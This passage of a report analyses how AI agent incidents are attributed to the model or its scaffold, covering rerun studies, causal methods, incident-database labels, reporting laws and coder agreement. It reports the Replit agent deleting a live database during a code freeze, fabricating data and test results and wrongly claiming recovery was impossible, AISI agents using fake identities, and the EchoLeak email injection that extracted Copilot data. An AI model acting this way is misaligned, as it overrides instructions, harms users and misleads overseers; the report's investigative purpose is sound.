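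Some scaffold comparisons find almost no difference. Wang and colleagues reran ten destructive incidents in two commercial products and compared the results with those from their own simple scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in three of 30 sessions in both the product and the simple scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in three of 30 sessions in the product and four of 30 in the simple scaffold. However, neither model caused any harm in either scaffold in eight of the ten incidents, so those eight couldn't show a scaffold reducing harm.

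### Experiments that change both

Few studies fill in all four cells of a table like the invented company's. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds. The study covered 60,112 scored answers to questions about bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of test explained 15.1%.

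That average combines large effects in opposite directions. One scaffold, map-reduce, breaks a question into parts for several copies of a model and combines their answers. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras found that the scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question to the copies, so part of the change may come from what the test measured rather than how safely the models behaved. Still, a scaffold that helps one model can clearly hurt another.

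Wang and colleagues found that the effect of a warning also depended on the model. Using incidents that each model repeated most of the time, they added to every tool output a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Without the warning, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, but the rate for other models was as high as 62%. A developer who tested the warning only on Claude would blame the scaffold alone. Across 51 combinations of 11 models and five scaffolds, Feng and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold matters more for stronger models, while weaker ones remain vulnerable in every scaffold.

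A factor can appear to explain little of the variance simply because the experiment varied it too little. In Wang and colleagues' main results, differences between the reconstructed incidents explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explain only 2%, but all five models were current ones. Older or weaker models, tested with the same setup, repeated 23 incidents that none of the five had repeated. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, repeated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Relative to a current model, the older model is a but-for cause of that loss.

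*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) shows that separating a model's effect from its scaffold's depends heavily on observing each in more than one combination. It studies coding ability, not harm. Among models and scaffolds that each appeared in at least two combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. But in the full data, 93 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 scaffolds had only one model. For most of those runs, the split between model and scaffold came largely from the statistical method's starting assumptions. An incident record usually has the same problem, because it describes one model in one scaffold on one occasion.

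### Older methods for finding causes

Accident investigators have long had to find causes without rerunning events. The but-for test, which lawyers use, counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test can be done as a thought experiment, but it can give the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. Suppose an agent deletes a folder at noon, and a faulty clean-up script would have deleted it at one o'clock. The folder is lost with or without the agent, so under the test the agent did not cause the loss, even though it deleted the folder.

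*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this in a system for auditing groups of agents. The system first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which removes the script. It then gives each remaining cause a degree of responsibility between zero and one. If two commands contributed and either would have been enough, each gets a half. A cause that was decisive on its own gets one. Several causes can be decisive, so the degrees need not add up to one. In the 29 double-counted tasks of the invented example, the model and the scaffold would each score one, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Both figures are correct, because a degree of responsibility measures how close a factor came to being decisive, while a Shapley share is a portion of a fixed total.

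Du and Chen accept a cause only after rerunning the events without it. An exact rerun requires fixed model weights and software that gives the same output every time. An investigator studying a commercial model behind an online service has to rely on repeated runs and accept a margin of error. Reading the logs alone is much less reliable. Du and Chen cite a benchmark on which the best log-reading methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

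Engineers also use fault trees, which work backwards from the harm through "and" and "or" branches. At the invented company, files are lost if the agent issues a wrong delete command *and* the scaffold lets it through *and* no backup exists. The tree shows that fixing any one of the three prevents the loss. Estimating the probabilities is harder. Engineers often estimate the chance of each fault separately and multiply, but an agent's chance of issuing a bad command depends on the scaffold around it, so a rate measured in one product may be badly wrong in another.

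Both methods can stop at technical causes. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use, also covers organisational ones. Ezell and colleagues describe its four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. AISI's incident fits these levels fairly well. The agent's use of fake identities was the unsafe act, and the hard task, the faulty prompts and the open internet were preconditions. Supervision was weak because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. At the organisational level, AISI had judged the internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

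Findings at the upper levels of HFACS need evidence that an agent's logs don't contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists design changes, documented safeguards and approval procedures among the records to keep. HFACS also has no obvious place for a model's training, which is a precondition from the operator's point of view and an organisational decision from the developer's. Even trained coders sometimes classify the same accident differently.

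In the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's broader view, accidents happen when a system fails to enforce limits on its own behaviour, even though every component may work as its designers intended. AISI's internet connection and general security monitoring both did what AISI wanted, and the monitoring caught the agents after the fact, but no control kept the agents from acting against outsiders. Lemieux and Abouzeid draw on Leveson when they say that such behaviour results from failed controls across the organisation and its technology "rather than from an inherent property of the agent". This view helps identify everyone who could have prevented an incident. But it can hide a difference like the one between Mythos 5 and Sol, if that difference is real, because the controls around the two models were much the same.

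Ezell and colleagues adapt these ideas to AI agents with three groups of factors: system, contextual and cognitive. A cognitive error is a visible failure to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Without assuming that agents think like people, they treat these errors as products of the system and its context, so a cognitive label marks where the failure became visible, which may not be where it began. Their "system" group covers training as well as system prompts and scaffolding, so it would have to be subdivided to separate model causes from scaffold causes.

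They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let a malicious email extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot. The public evidence shows that Copilot's scaffold failed to filter the email. It doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a legitimate request, or recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. Reruns haven't settled this, because no model leaked the data when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called the hidden request an attack. Newer models may be better at resisting, or the reconstruction may lack some detail of the product. Eleven other reconstructions failed at first because such a detail was missing, and eight of them produced the reported harm once the team restored it.

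### Whether harm can be divided at all

Some researchers would reject the question of how much harm is due to the model. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) evaluates the scaffold with the model inside it. In its tests, GPT-5.4 completed more tasks in Codex than in OpenClaw but behaved less safely, because it took many more actions in Codex. On this view, a model has no rate of harm of its own, because it can act only through a scaffold, even if that scaffold is just a bare prompt. Harm would then depend on the model and scaffold together and could not be divided into a share for each.

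The comparison with a rectangle is fair, because nobody can divide the area between the two sides. But we can still calculate how much area would be lost if one side were a metre shorter. Similarly, the 30 points in the invented example are the harm the company would avoid by putting model B into scaffold X, not a share of the harm that belongs to model A alone. Such a division is always relative to a possible repair, so a developer and an operator can name different causes of the same loss and both be right.

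On this reply, the division between model and scaffold failures is useful only if people compare all the effects of each repair, including its drawbacks. When Wang and colleagues had a simulated user confirm each risky action, none of the five models caused harm. But the agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna finished seven of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

Swapping models is also a crude test. It can show that the model matters, but two models differ in thousands of ways, so it doesn't identify what a developer should train away. Wang and colleagues got closer by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a logged incident. They reran the same model from just before the harmful step in 208 harmful sessions, with one change to its input. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 62 of those, two or more edits each did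 so, the same kind of overlap as in the invented example. In another 42 sessions, no edit halved the rate, and the model still took the harmful step even with a prominent warning in its input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of the 42, and GPT-5.6 Luna for none. For those 42 sessions, changing the model looks more promising than changing the text around it.

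## What the cause fields in incident databases record

Wang and colleagues could test what led an agent to cause harm because they had a full log of every session, but people who study incidents through a public database have only the entry. The Replit deletion is a good test of how much they can learn from an entry, since three of the databases cover it and Replit announced a repair.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using Replit's AI agent to build an app in a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to ask permission before changing anything, but it deleted the live database, which by his account listed 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results, and it delayed recovery by wrongly claiming that the deletion couldn't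 be reversed.

### The Replit entry, field by field

The entry's three cause labels list the entity as "AI", the intent as "unintentional" and the timing as "post-deployment". A program chose them from a scheme that MIT researchers designed, and the database marks them as machine-classified.

The database defines the entity field as recording which entity, if any, "is presented as the main cause of the risk", so the label describes the coverage. In the headlines of all five attached news reports, Replit or its AI deletes the data, and two include the phrase "goes rogue", so "AI" is a fair summary. The label would be just as fair if Replit's engineers had found that a faulty tool sent a harmless command to the wrong database, as long as the coverage stayed the same.

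The wording makes more sense given that the scheme's designers meant it for classifying risks, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. MIT's tracker later applied it to incidents. A paper that warns of a future risk has no event to investigate, so a coder can record only how the paper presents the cause. The deletion of Lemkin's database had an actual cause, which may differ from the one reporters presented.

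The other two labels narrow the possibilities even less. "Unintentional" means that the sources present the outcome as unexpected, which fits an agent that lost track of the freeze but could also fit one that registered the freeze and went ahead anyway to finish its task. "Post-deployment" means that the harm occurred after deployment, when a flaw from training would also show up. The entry's risk category, "lack of capability or robustness", sounds more like a diagnosis, but the program chose it using only the same news reports.

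The list of implicated systems contains "Replit AI agent", "vibe coding platform", "LLM-integrated code assistant", "AI agent systems" and "Enterprise AI systems". The last three are types of product, and none of the five is the model that the agent ran on. Without the model's name, readers can't check whether other products built on it have the same problem, and researchers don't know which model to rerun. The same five items appear, along with Replit, as the alleged developers and deployers, so product types are listed as their own developers and deployers. Lemkin appears only among those harmed, although he ran the project and was arguably its operator as well as its user.

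The most useful evidence about the cause is in one of the attached articles, not in any field. In The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), a Replit spokesperson describes the fix. Replit would now automatically keep the production database, which holds an app's live data, separate from the development database. The spokesperson said this had previously "required manual configuration by the developer", meaning the customer building the app.

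The repair shows that a command from the agent could reach live data, and that the same command would have done much less damage if the two databases had been separate. The shared database was therefore a cause under the but-for test. The reruns by Wang and colleagues support this, since no agent destroyed live records when the tests used a temporary database. But the repair doesn't show why the agent issued a destructive command during a freeze, whether anything besides a sentence in the chat enforced the freeze, or whether a different model would have followed it.

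Companies also tend to repair what they can change quickly. Replit could alter its own database settings within days, while changing a model's behavior takes longer and may depend on another company. Replit's choice of repair is therefore weak evidence that the environment mattered more than the model. The spokesperson also described improving prompts as "an ongoing battle", so Replit doesn't seem to have thought the database was the whole problem. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was conducting a full postmortem, but the entry's five reports don't include one.

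Lemkin's screenshots show what looks like a confession from the agent: "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it." This is good evidence that he had given the instruction, but poor evidence of why the agent didn't follow it. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and this agent had also been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

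### Schemes that look for a technical cause

The AIID also hosts optional sets of labels, including one called Goals, Methods and Failures, designed by Pittaras and McGregor. Their paper, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, acknowledges that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed and sets out a way to make an informed guess. An annotator first labels the system's goal, which is usually clear from the news. The annotator then uses technical knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal to infer how the system worked and what probably went wrong. Each label is marked "known" for near-certainty or "potential" for weaker but still above-average confidence.

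A worked example of assigning causes is an incident in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The software's goal was translation, and the causes given are "distributional bias" and "limited training data". These causes are inferred from two earlier incidents involving other companies' translation software, and from experts' knowledge that such software struggles with languages that have little training text.

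These are sensible guesses, but they rely on what usually goes wrong with translation software. If Facebook had installed the wrong version of its program that week, annotators following the same steps would still have blamed the training data. Mistakes can also spread because annotators use earlier labels to choose later ones, so a hundred incidents labelled "limited training data" would not be a hundred independent findings.

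Pittaras and McGregor report that 49% of the labels in their first batch of 41 incidents were "known" and 51% "potential". These figures cover goals and methods as well as causes, so they make causes look better established than they probably were. Their averages imply about 304 labels in total, 148 of them known. If all 49 goal labels were known, which is close to how they describe goals, then only 99 of the 255 method and cause labels (39%) were known.

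Annotators can create new labels, so one of them could record a fault in the scaffold by adding "no confirmation step". They can't record an operator's bad decision, because the scheme covers only technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives. Even a correct technical label can be too broad to act on. Ezell and colleagues mention a Korean chatbot, Luda, that made offensive remarks about minorities and received the label "distributional bias". They suggest that, with more information, an investigator could find out whether the company's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had caused the bias.

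Another set comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page covers 100 incidents, each labelled independently by two people. It has a field for "causative factors within AI system", with three main values:

- *Specification* (45 incidents) means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted.
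- *Robustness* (35 incidents) means that the system became unsafe because of its surroundings or its inputs.
- *Assurance* (16 incidents) means that nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it ran.

Another 22 incidents are marked unclear. The numbers add up to more than 100 because an incident can have several factors. The Replit deletion would qualify for all three labels because the agent did what Lemkin had forbidden, it had access to live data, and his freeze failed to stop it. None of these labels would show whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

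CSETv0 does have a field for the party with operational control of the system, which is close to what "operator" means here. It records who was in charge, but not whether anything they did contributed to the harm. CSET's later set, CSETv1, focuses on types of harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIID has not applied any of these sets to its whole database, and the Replit entry has only the MIT labels.

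### A generated explanation and a causal role

The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* entry has fields for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, but none for the cause. The closest thing is a machine-written paragraph on why the event counts as an incident. It attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse", but misuse is something a person does, and the paragraph doesn't mention anything that Lemkin or anyone else did wrong. Either a malfunction or misuse is enough to meet the OECD's definition of an incident, so classifying the event didn't require choosing between them. The paragraph also calls the data loss permanent, although the AIID's description implies that recovery was possible.

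The Agent Incident Registry has a field called causal role, but its four values record who acted rather than what caused the incident. Kumar and colleagues found that the agent acted in 380 of their 487 records, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on the AI's output in 36. In the other two, someone only got the system to produce a response. The Replit deletion belongs in the group where the agent acted, as does any case in which an attacker's hidden text leads an agent to send out private data without a human decision in between. Even on the narrower question of who acted, they marked 113 records as debatable.

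Other fields in the registry come closer to recording causes. One records which part of a system was involved, and its values include agent frameworks, plug-ins and memory stores, all of which belong to the scaffold. Another records which safeguards existed and whether they failed. In the Replit case, a missing confirmation step would go in this field. But for 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information about how safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues rightly mark these as "unknown" instead of assuming that there was no safeguard.

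| Scheme | What its main cause field records | Can it express "scaffold"? | Can it express "operator"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT labels | The entity that the sources present as the main cause | No, "AI" covers both model and scaffold | Only as "human", which also covers users |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Known or potential technical failures | Yes, if an annotator creates a suitable label | No |
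| CSETv0 | Failures of specification, robustness or assurance | No | As the party in control, but not as a cause |
| OECD monitor | It has no such field | Only in the generated text | Only in the generated text |
| Agent Incident Registry | Who or what acted | Partly, through other fields | It has no specific label |

Better categories would help, but the registry's empty fields suggest that the larger problem is a lack of evidence to put in them.

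### The evidence an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues start from possible causes and list the information that would confirm or exclude them. The AIID entry and The Cyber Express' article on the Replit deletion provide little of that information.

| Evidence | What it could settle | What the entry and article provide |
|---|---|---|
| System and user prompts | Whether the freeze was still in the model's input when it acted, and what standing instructions Replit had given it | Lemkin's account of his own instructions |
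| Exact model and software versions, with a log of changes | Which model to rerun, and whether a recent update had changed the agent | Nothing |
| Logs from the scaffold | Whether any check ran before the command went through | Nothing |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it overlooked the freeze or went ahead despite it | Only what the agent wrote afterwards |
| Tool permissions, and the state of each tool before and after | Which databases the agent could reach, and with whose authority | Replit's statement that separating them had required manual setup |

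Some of this evidence might still be inconclusive. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its action. This is partly why they also want investigators to be able to reconstruct incidents, which requires the same model version, settings and surrounding software.

They suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators, because logs can contain personal data and trade secrets. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. The evidence about an incident may therefore be gone before anyone asks for it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has the same worry and wants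 companies to record such information continuously, before anything goes wrong.

The public record of a failure can have gaps even when security experts have studied it closely, as with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot. The public advisories explain well how a malicious email could get private data out of Copilot without the user clicking on it, but they give much less detail about why each defence failed. Copilot's scaffold let the email in and let the data out, but Microsoft has not published the scaffold's design, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter was missing, badly built or bypassed by a cleverly written email. It is also unclear how many other emails would have worked.

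Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but the public knows less about this fix than about Replit's. Ezell and colleagues say investigators still need records of the patch, the email, the prompts Copilot built from it, and the model's reasoning. Microsoft might have improved a filter, limited where Copilot could send data, or made the model better at ignoring instructions in emails. Each fix would suggest a different weakness and a different remaining risk for products that use the same model or a similar scaffold.

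### What companies must report, and who can read it

Governments can demand evidence that the operators of a public database can only request. The strictest requirement is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter for developers whose models could pose large-scale risks. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a root-cause analysis of every serious incident. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

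Regulators may not see the full root cause analysis until the company has already chosen its repair. Signatory companies must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, but it can omit the root cause. They must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The complete analysis is due in the final report, up to 60 days after the company has taken corrective measures and resolved the incident. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

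The Code is also voluntary. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), though the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026. The Code binds only the model's developer. When another company builds an agent on the model, that company holds the scaffold's system prompt, permissions and logs. The model's developer promises to make it easy for such companies to report incidents, but it may not have the evidence to judge their part in the harm.

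Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, leaves that article unchanged but postpones most of the rules on high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then the reporting duty covers little, and a general coding agent like Replit's would probably fall outside it even afterwards. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft forms include the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leave the definitive root cause to the final report.

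The same amendment gives the AI Office stronger powers over certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems of this kind go to the AI Office. It can order a company to provide access to its systems, explain them and preserve data. These powers would cover much of the evidence that Ezell and colleagues list. The public would still not see the incident reports, but the Office must publish its decisions when it finds a violation or makes a company's commitments binding, so an explanation of an incident could become public at the end of an enforcement case.

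California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers far fewer events. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company must establish what its model did and how before it can tell whether it has to report such a case. The Replit agent's fake data would not qualify because it misled a customer rather than the model's developer.

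As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires a report to include only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a short, plain description. It doesn't require a root-cause analysis. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and provides for an anonymised annual summary from 2027. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition of an incident.

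The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has more useful categories than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the person reporting can mark the AI system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can select overreliance, intentional misuse or human error. The reporter can also describe failures of the data, the model and the wider system separately, so a missing confirmation step need not be recorded as a model fault. These categories may eventually affect mandatory reports too, since the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to align with the OECD wherever possible. The OECD's own monitor does not use them in its Replit entry, which gives only "malfunction and misuse" as the explanation.

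## How far people and programs agree when they code causes

The OECD's reporting framework lets people mark an AI system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, but this helps only if different people would mark the same incident the same way. Researchers can test this by having two coders label the same records separately. Raw agreement, the share of records that both coders label the same way, can be high just because both gave nearly every record the same label.

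Suppose two coders read 100 incident records and label the main cause of each as "AI" or "human". The numbers are invented.

| | Coder 2: AI | Coder 2: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: AI | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Coder 1: human | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The coders agree on 90 records. But each of them chose "AI" 94% of the time, so they would usually have agreed even if they had handed out their labels at random. Both would have said "AI" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of records and "human" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, a total of 88.72%. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

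kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, zero means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If the coders had each used both labels equally often and still agreed on 90 records, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

The low kappa points to a real problem here, although kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the records have the same cause, because the coders then have little opportunity to show skill. At least one coder chose "human" for 11 of the records, but both chose it for only one. The two coders would therefore produce very different lists of harms caused by people.

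Kappa measures reliability (how consistently coders give the same record the same label), not validity (how well the label matches what caused the harm). For example, two coders who read the same mistaken article can agree perfectly on the wrong cause.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts AI failures into six classes, including model hallucination, faults in the software that serves the model, and gaps in testing. An engineer at Meta labelled 20 of its incidents without seeing the author's labels, and the paper reports that all 20 matched. One incident was an error by a Waymo car in unusual lighting, which could have counted as a model failure or a testing gap. Both coders chose the testing gap because it was "the named cause", so they would have agreed just as well if the description had been wrong. The 20 matches are decent evidence that the classes are unambiguous, but weaker than the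 author claims, because two coders who really agreed 90% of the time would still match on all 20 about 12% of the time.

### MIT's pilot with ten incidents

A program chose the cause labels on the Replit entry, using the scheme that MIT's tracker applies to the whole AI Incident Database. In early spot checks that the AI Incident Database published in April 2025, about 20% of incidents seemed to have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test.

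The team took ten incidents from the database: one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains, plus a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports attached to each incident and classified it under five taxonomies. They followed the same instructions as the program and could not use outside information or prior knowledge of the incident. They then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which the team used to score eight language models. Four were versions of Anthropic's Claude (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5), two came from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), and the others were Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

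| Taxonomy | What the coder decides | Labels compared | How the models did with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of ten types | 100 | Several matched or beat the experts' level of agreement |
| EU risk level | Which tier of the AI Act the system falls into | 10 | Much worse than the experts |
| Causal | Entity, intent and timing | 30 | All eight beat the experts' level comfortably |
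| Domain | Which of seven broad risks applies | 10 | Most were close to the experts' level |
| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower risks applies | 10 | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

Severity and EU risk level have ordered categories, so MIT measured agreement on them with a quadratically weighted kappa, which counts a gap of three points on the scale nine times as much as a gap of one. The two experts' agreement was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level, which the usual rule of thumb classes as "fair" and "moderate". MIT suggests that the reviewers' different experience, incomplete reports and the need for judgement all contributed to the disagreement. The low score for severity is discouraging for coding causes, because news stories usually contain much more about the harm than about its cause.

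The models had the most trouble with the EU risk level. Four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the experts' consensus less than chance would predict. The team then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level on every taxonomy. But the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the results may overstate how well they work on new ones. MIT plans to hold back a separate set of incidents for later checks.

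There are so few incidents that changing one label moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points on the taxonomies with one label per incident. MIT acknowledges this and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

The human baseline is also easy to beat, because MIT compared two experts with each other but compared each model with the consensus the experts reached after discussion. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each expert independently picks the right one 80% of the time. The experts will agree on 68% of incidents, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If their discussion then produces a correct answer key, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match the key on 80% of incidents. The model beats the baseline by 12 points, although it is no more accurate than either expert. A fairer test would check whether the model agrees with each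 expert's original labels as often as the experts agree with each other.

MIT tells the tracker's users that the program agrees with expert consensus about as much as two independent experts agree with each other. That describes the scores accurately, but it makes the program sound closer to an expert than the pilot can establish.

MIT also ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 repeated its answer 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. This consistency is a useful kind of reliability for a database that needs stable labels, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

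### Why the causal score does not separate model from scaffold

MIT found the causal taxonomy the easiest of the five for the models. The 30 labels behind the causal score don't test whether anyone can distinguish a model failure from a scaffold failure, so the score doesn't show that programs are good at finding causes.

Ten of the labels concern the entity, where "AI" covers both model and scaffold. If one reviewer blamed the model for the Replit deletion and the other blamed the software around it, both would choose "AI" and the study would count this as agreement. Their agreement score would not fall even if they disagreed in this way about every incident in the sample.

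Another ten labels concern timing, and almost everything in the database happened after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* labels only 2% of incidents "pre-deployment". Two coders who assigned that label at random to 2% of incidents would agree about 96% of the time. Intent is a better test of agreement, since the tracker labels 51% of incidents as intentional, but neither timing nor intent helps to tell model failures from scaffolding failures.

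The causal score is the average rate of exact matches across these three fields, with no correction for chance. Two coders who agreed on all ten timing labels but only half of the other 20 labels would still score 67%.

The choice of incidents limits the test further. Only two of the ten came from the domain that covers AI safety, failures and limitations, where the question of whether the model or the scaffold failed comes up most often. Two others came from the domain that covers malicious actors. When a fraudster makes a fake video of a politician, the software has usually done what the fraudster asked, so there may be no malfunction to assign to the model or the scaffold.

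Reviewers could use only the attached reports, which made sense for checking a program that had no other input. The pilot therefore measured only whether people and programs assigned the same causes when given the same articles. A reviewer who knew that a company had later traced the fault to a broken tool would have had to ignore that information.

### Agreement in other collections

Coders tend to agree more when the articles answer the question directly. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), researchers had a language model read news about 100 incidents and identify the work tasks that involved AI. Its kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76, which is high for this field but below the reference level they had set.

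Judging whether a user relied too heavily on an AI system is harder, and closer to a judgement about cause. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), one author hand-coded 100 incidents without seeing the labels from a group of language models. The two sets of labels matched on 78 incidents, with a kappa of 0.53. Each set marked 37 incidents as overreliance, but only 26 incidents were in both. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because the paper also describes choosing 50 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance and 50 that they hadn't, which doesn't fit the figure of 37. If a database labelled users' mistakes this way, a human coder would reject about three in ten of the program's positive labels.

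The highest kappa for causes comes from people coding a much narrower kind of failure. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 incidents in live services that run AI models. Two people labelled about a fifth of the incidents as a trial, settled their differences and improved the rulebook. Five engineers then divided the full set between them. When the team relabelled 31 incidents, the new labels matched the old ones about 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). Raw agreement was about the same as in the invented table above, but kappa was far higher because no single label covered nearly all the incidents.

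So people can code root causes reliably, at least when they are engineers who understand the systems and have a tested rulebook. The rulebook's four causes were failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. None of these is a tendency that a model learned in training, so the engineers didn't have to decide whether the model or its surroundings had failed.

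### Whether the coders worked independently

An agreement figure means little if one coder has seen the other's answer. The second person who checked the Agent Incident Registry could see the existing labels. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this was not independent annotation, so they report no agreement statistic. They flag debatable records instead, including 65 of the 380 in which they say the agent acted. These flags are less informative than an independent second label, because they record only the doubts of people who had already settled on a label, but they are less misleading than an agreement statistic based on a reviewer who could see the answers.

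Coders can change many of their labels after seeing another answer. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorts 1,200 incidents into risk categories. Its author first labelled them without seeing the labels that several language models had agreed on. These blind labels differed from the models' consensus for 75% of the incidents, or about 900. The final labels differed for only 553, so the author must have switched to the models' label for roughly 350.

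Some of those changes were no doubt corrections. The author attributes the high rate of disagreement to ambiguous categories. This may be right, but a single reviewer's labels can't separate ambiguity from that person's habits or from mistakes the models share. The author acknowledges that one annotator can't measure agreement between annotators. Consensus among several models is also weak evidence that a label is valid, since the reviewer usually chose a different label from the one these models had agreed on.

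Researchers who code incidents independently don't always publish how often they agreed. For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the AIAAIC collection. Each week they separately coded the same batch of reports, then met to settle their disagreements and refine the codes. The paper describes this procedure but doesn't give the number of disagreements. The omission is partly excusable, because the categories were still changing and early disagreements are weak evidence about the final codebook. But the researchers could have had two new coders test the final codebook on new incidents.

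Their results would be useful if they were reliable. They attribute 34% of the incidents to human causes, 12% to technical causes in the AI, 5% to developers' decisions, and others to organisations and governments. An incident can have several causes. This scheme covers operators and users more fully than the MIT labels do, but its main technical category combines misinterpretation, hallucination, malfunction and inefficiency, so it includes both model and scaffolding failures.

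In one of their examples, a chatbot exposed users' private chat histories to other people. Two careful coders agreed after discussion to label the cause as hallucination, but that label may be wrong. If the histories were real, the model must have received them from somewhere, so a fault in the software that stores and delivers conversations seems at least as likely as an invention by the model.

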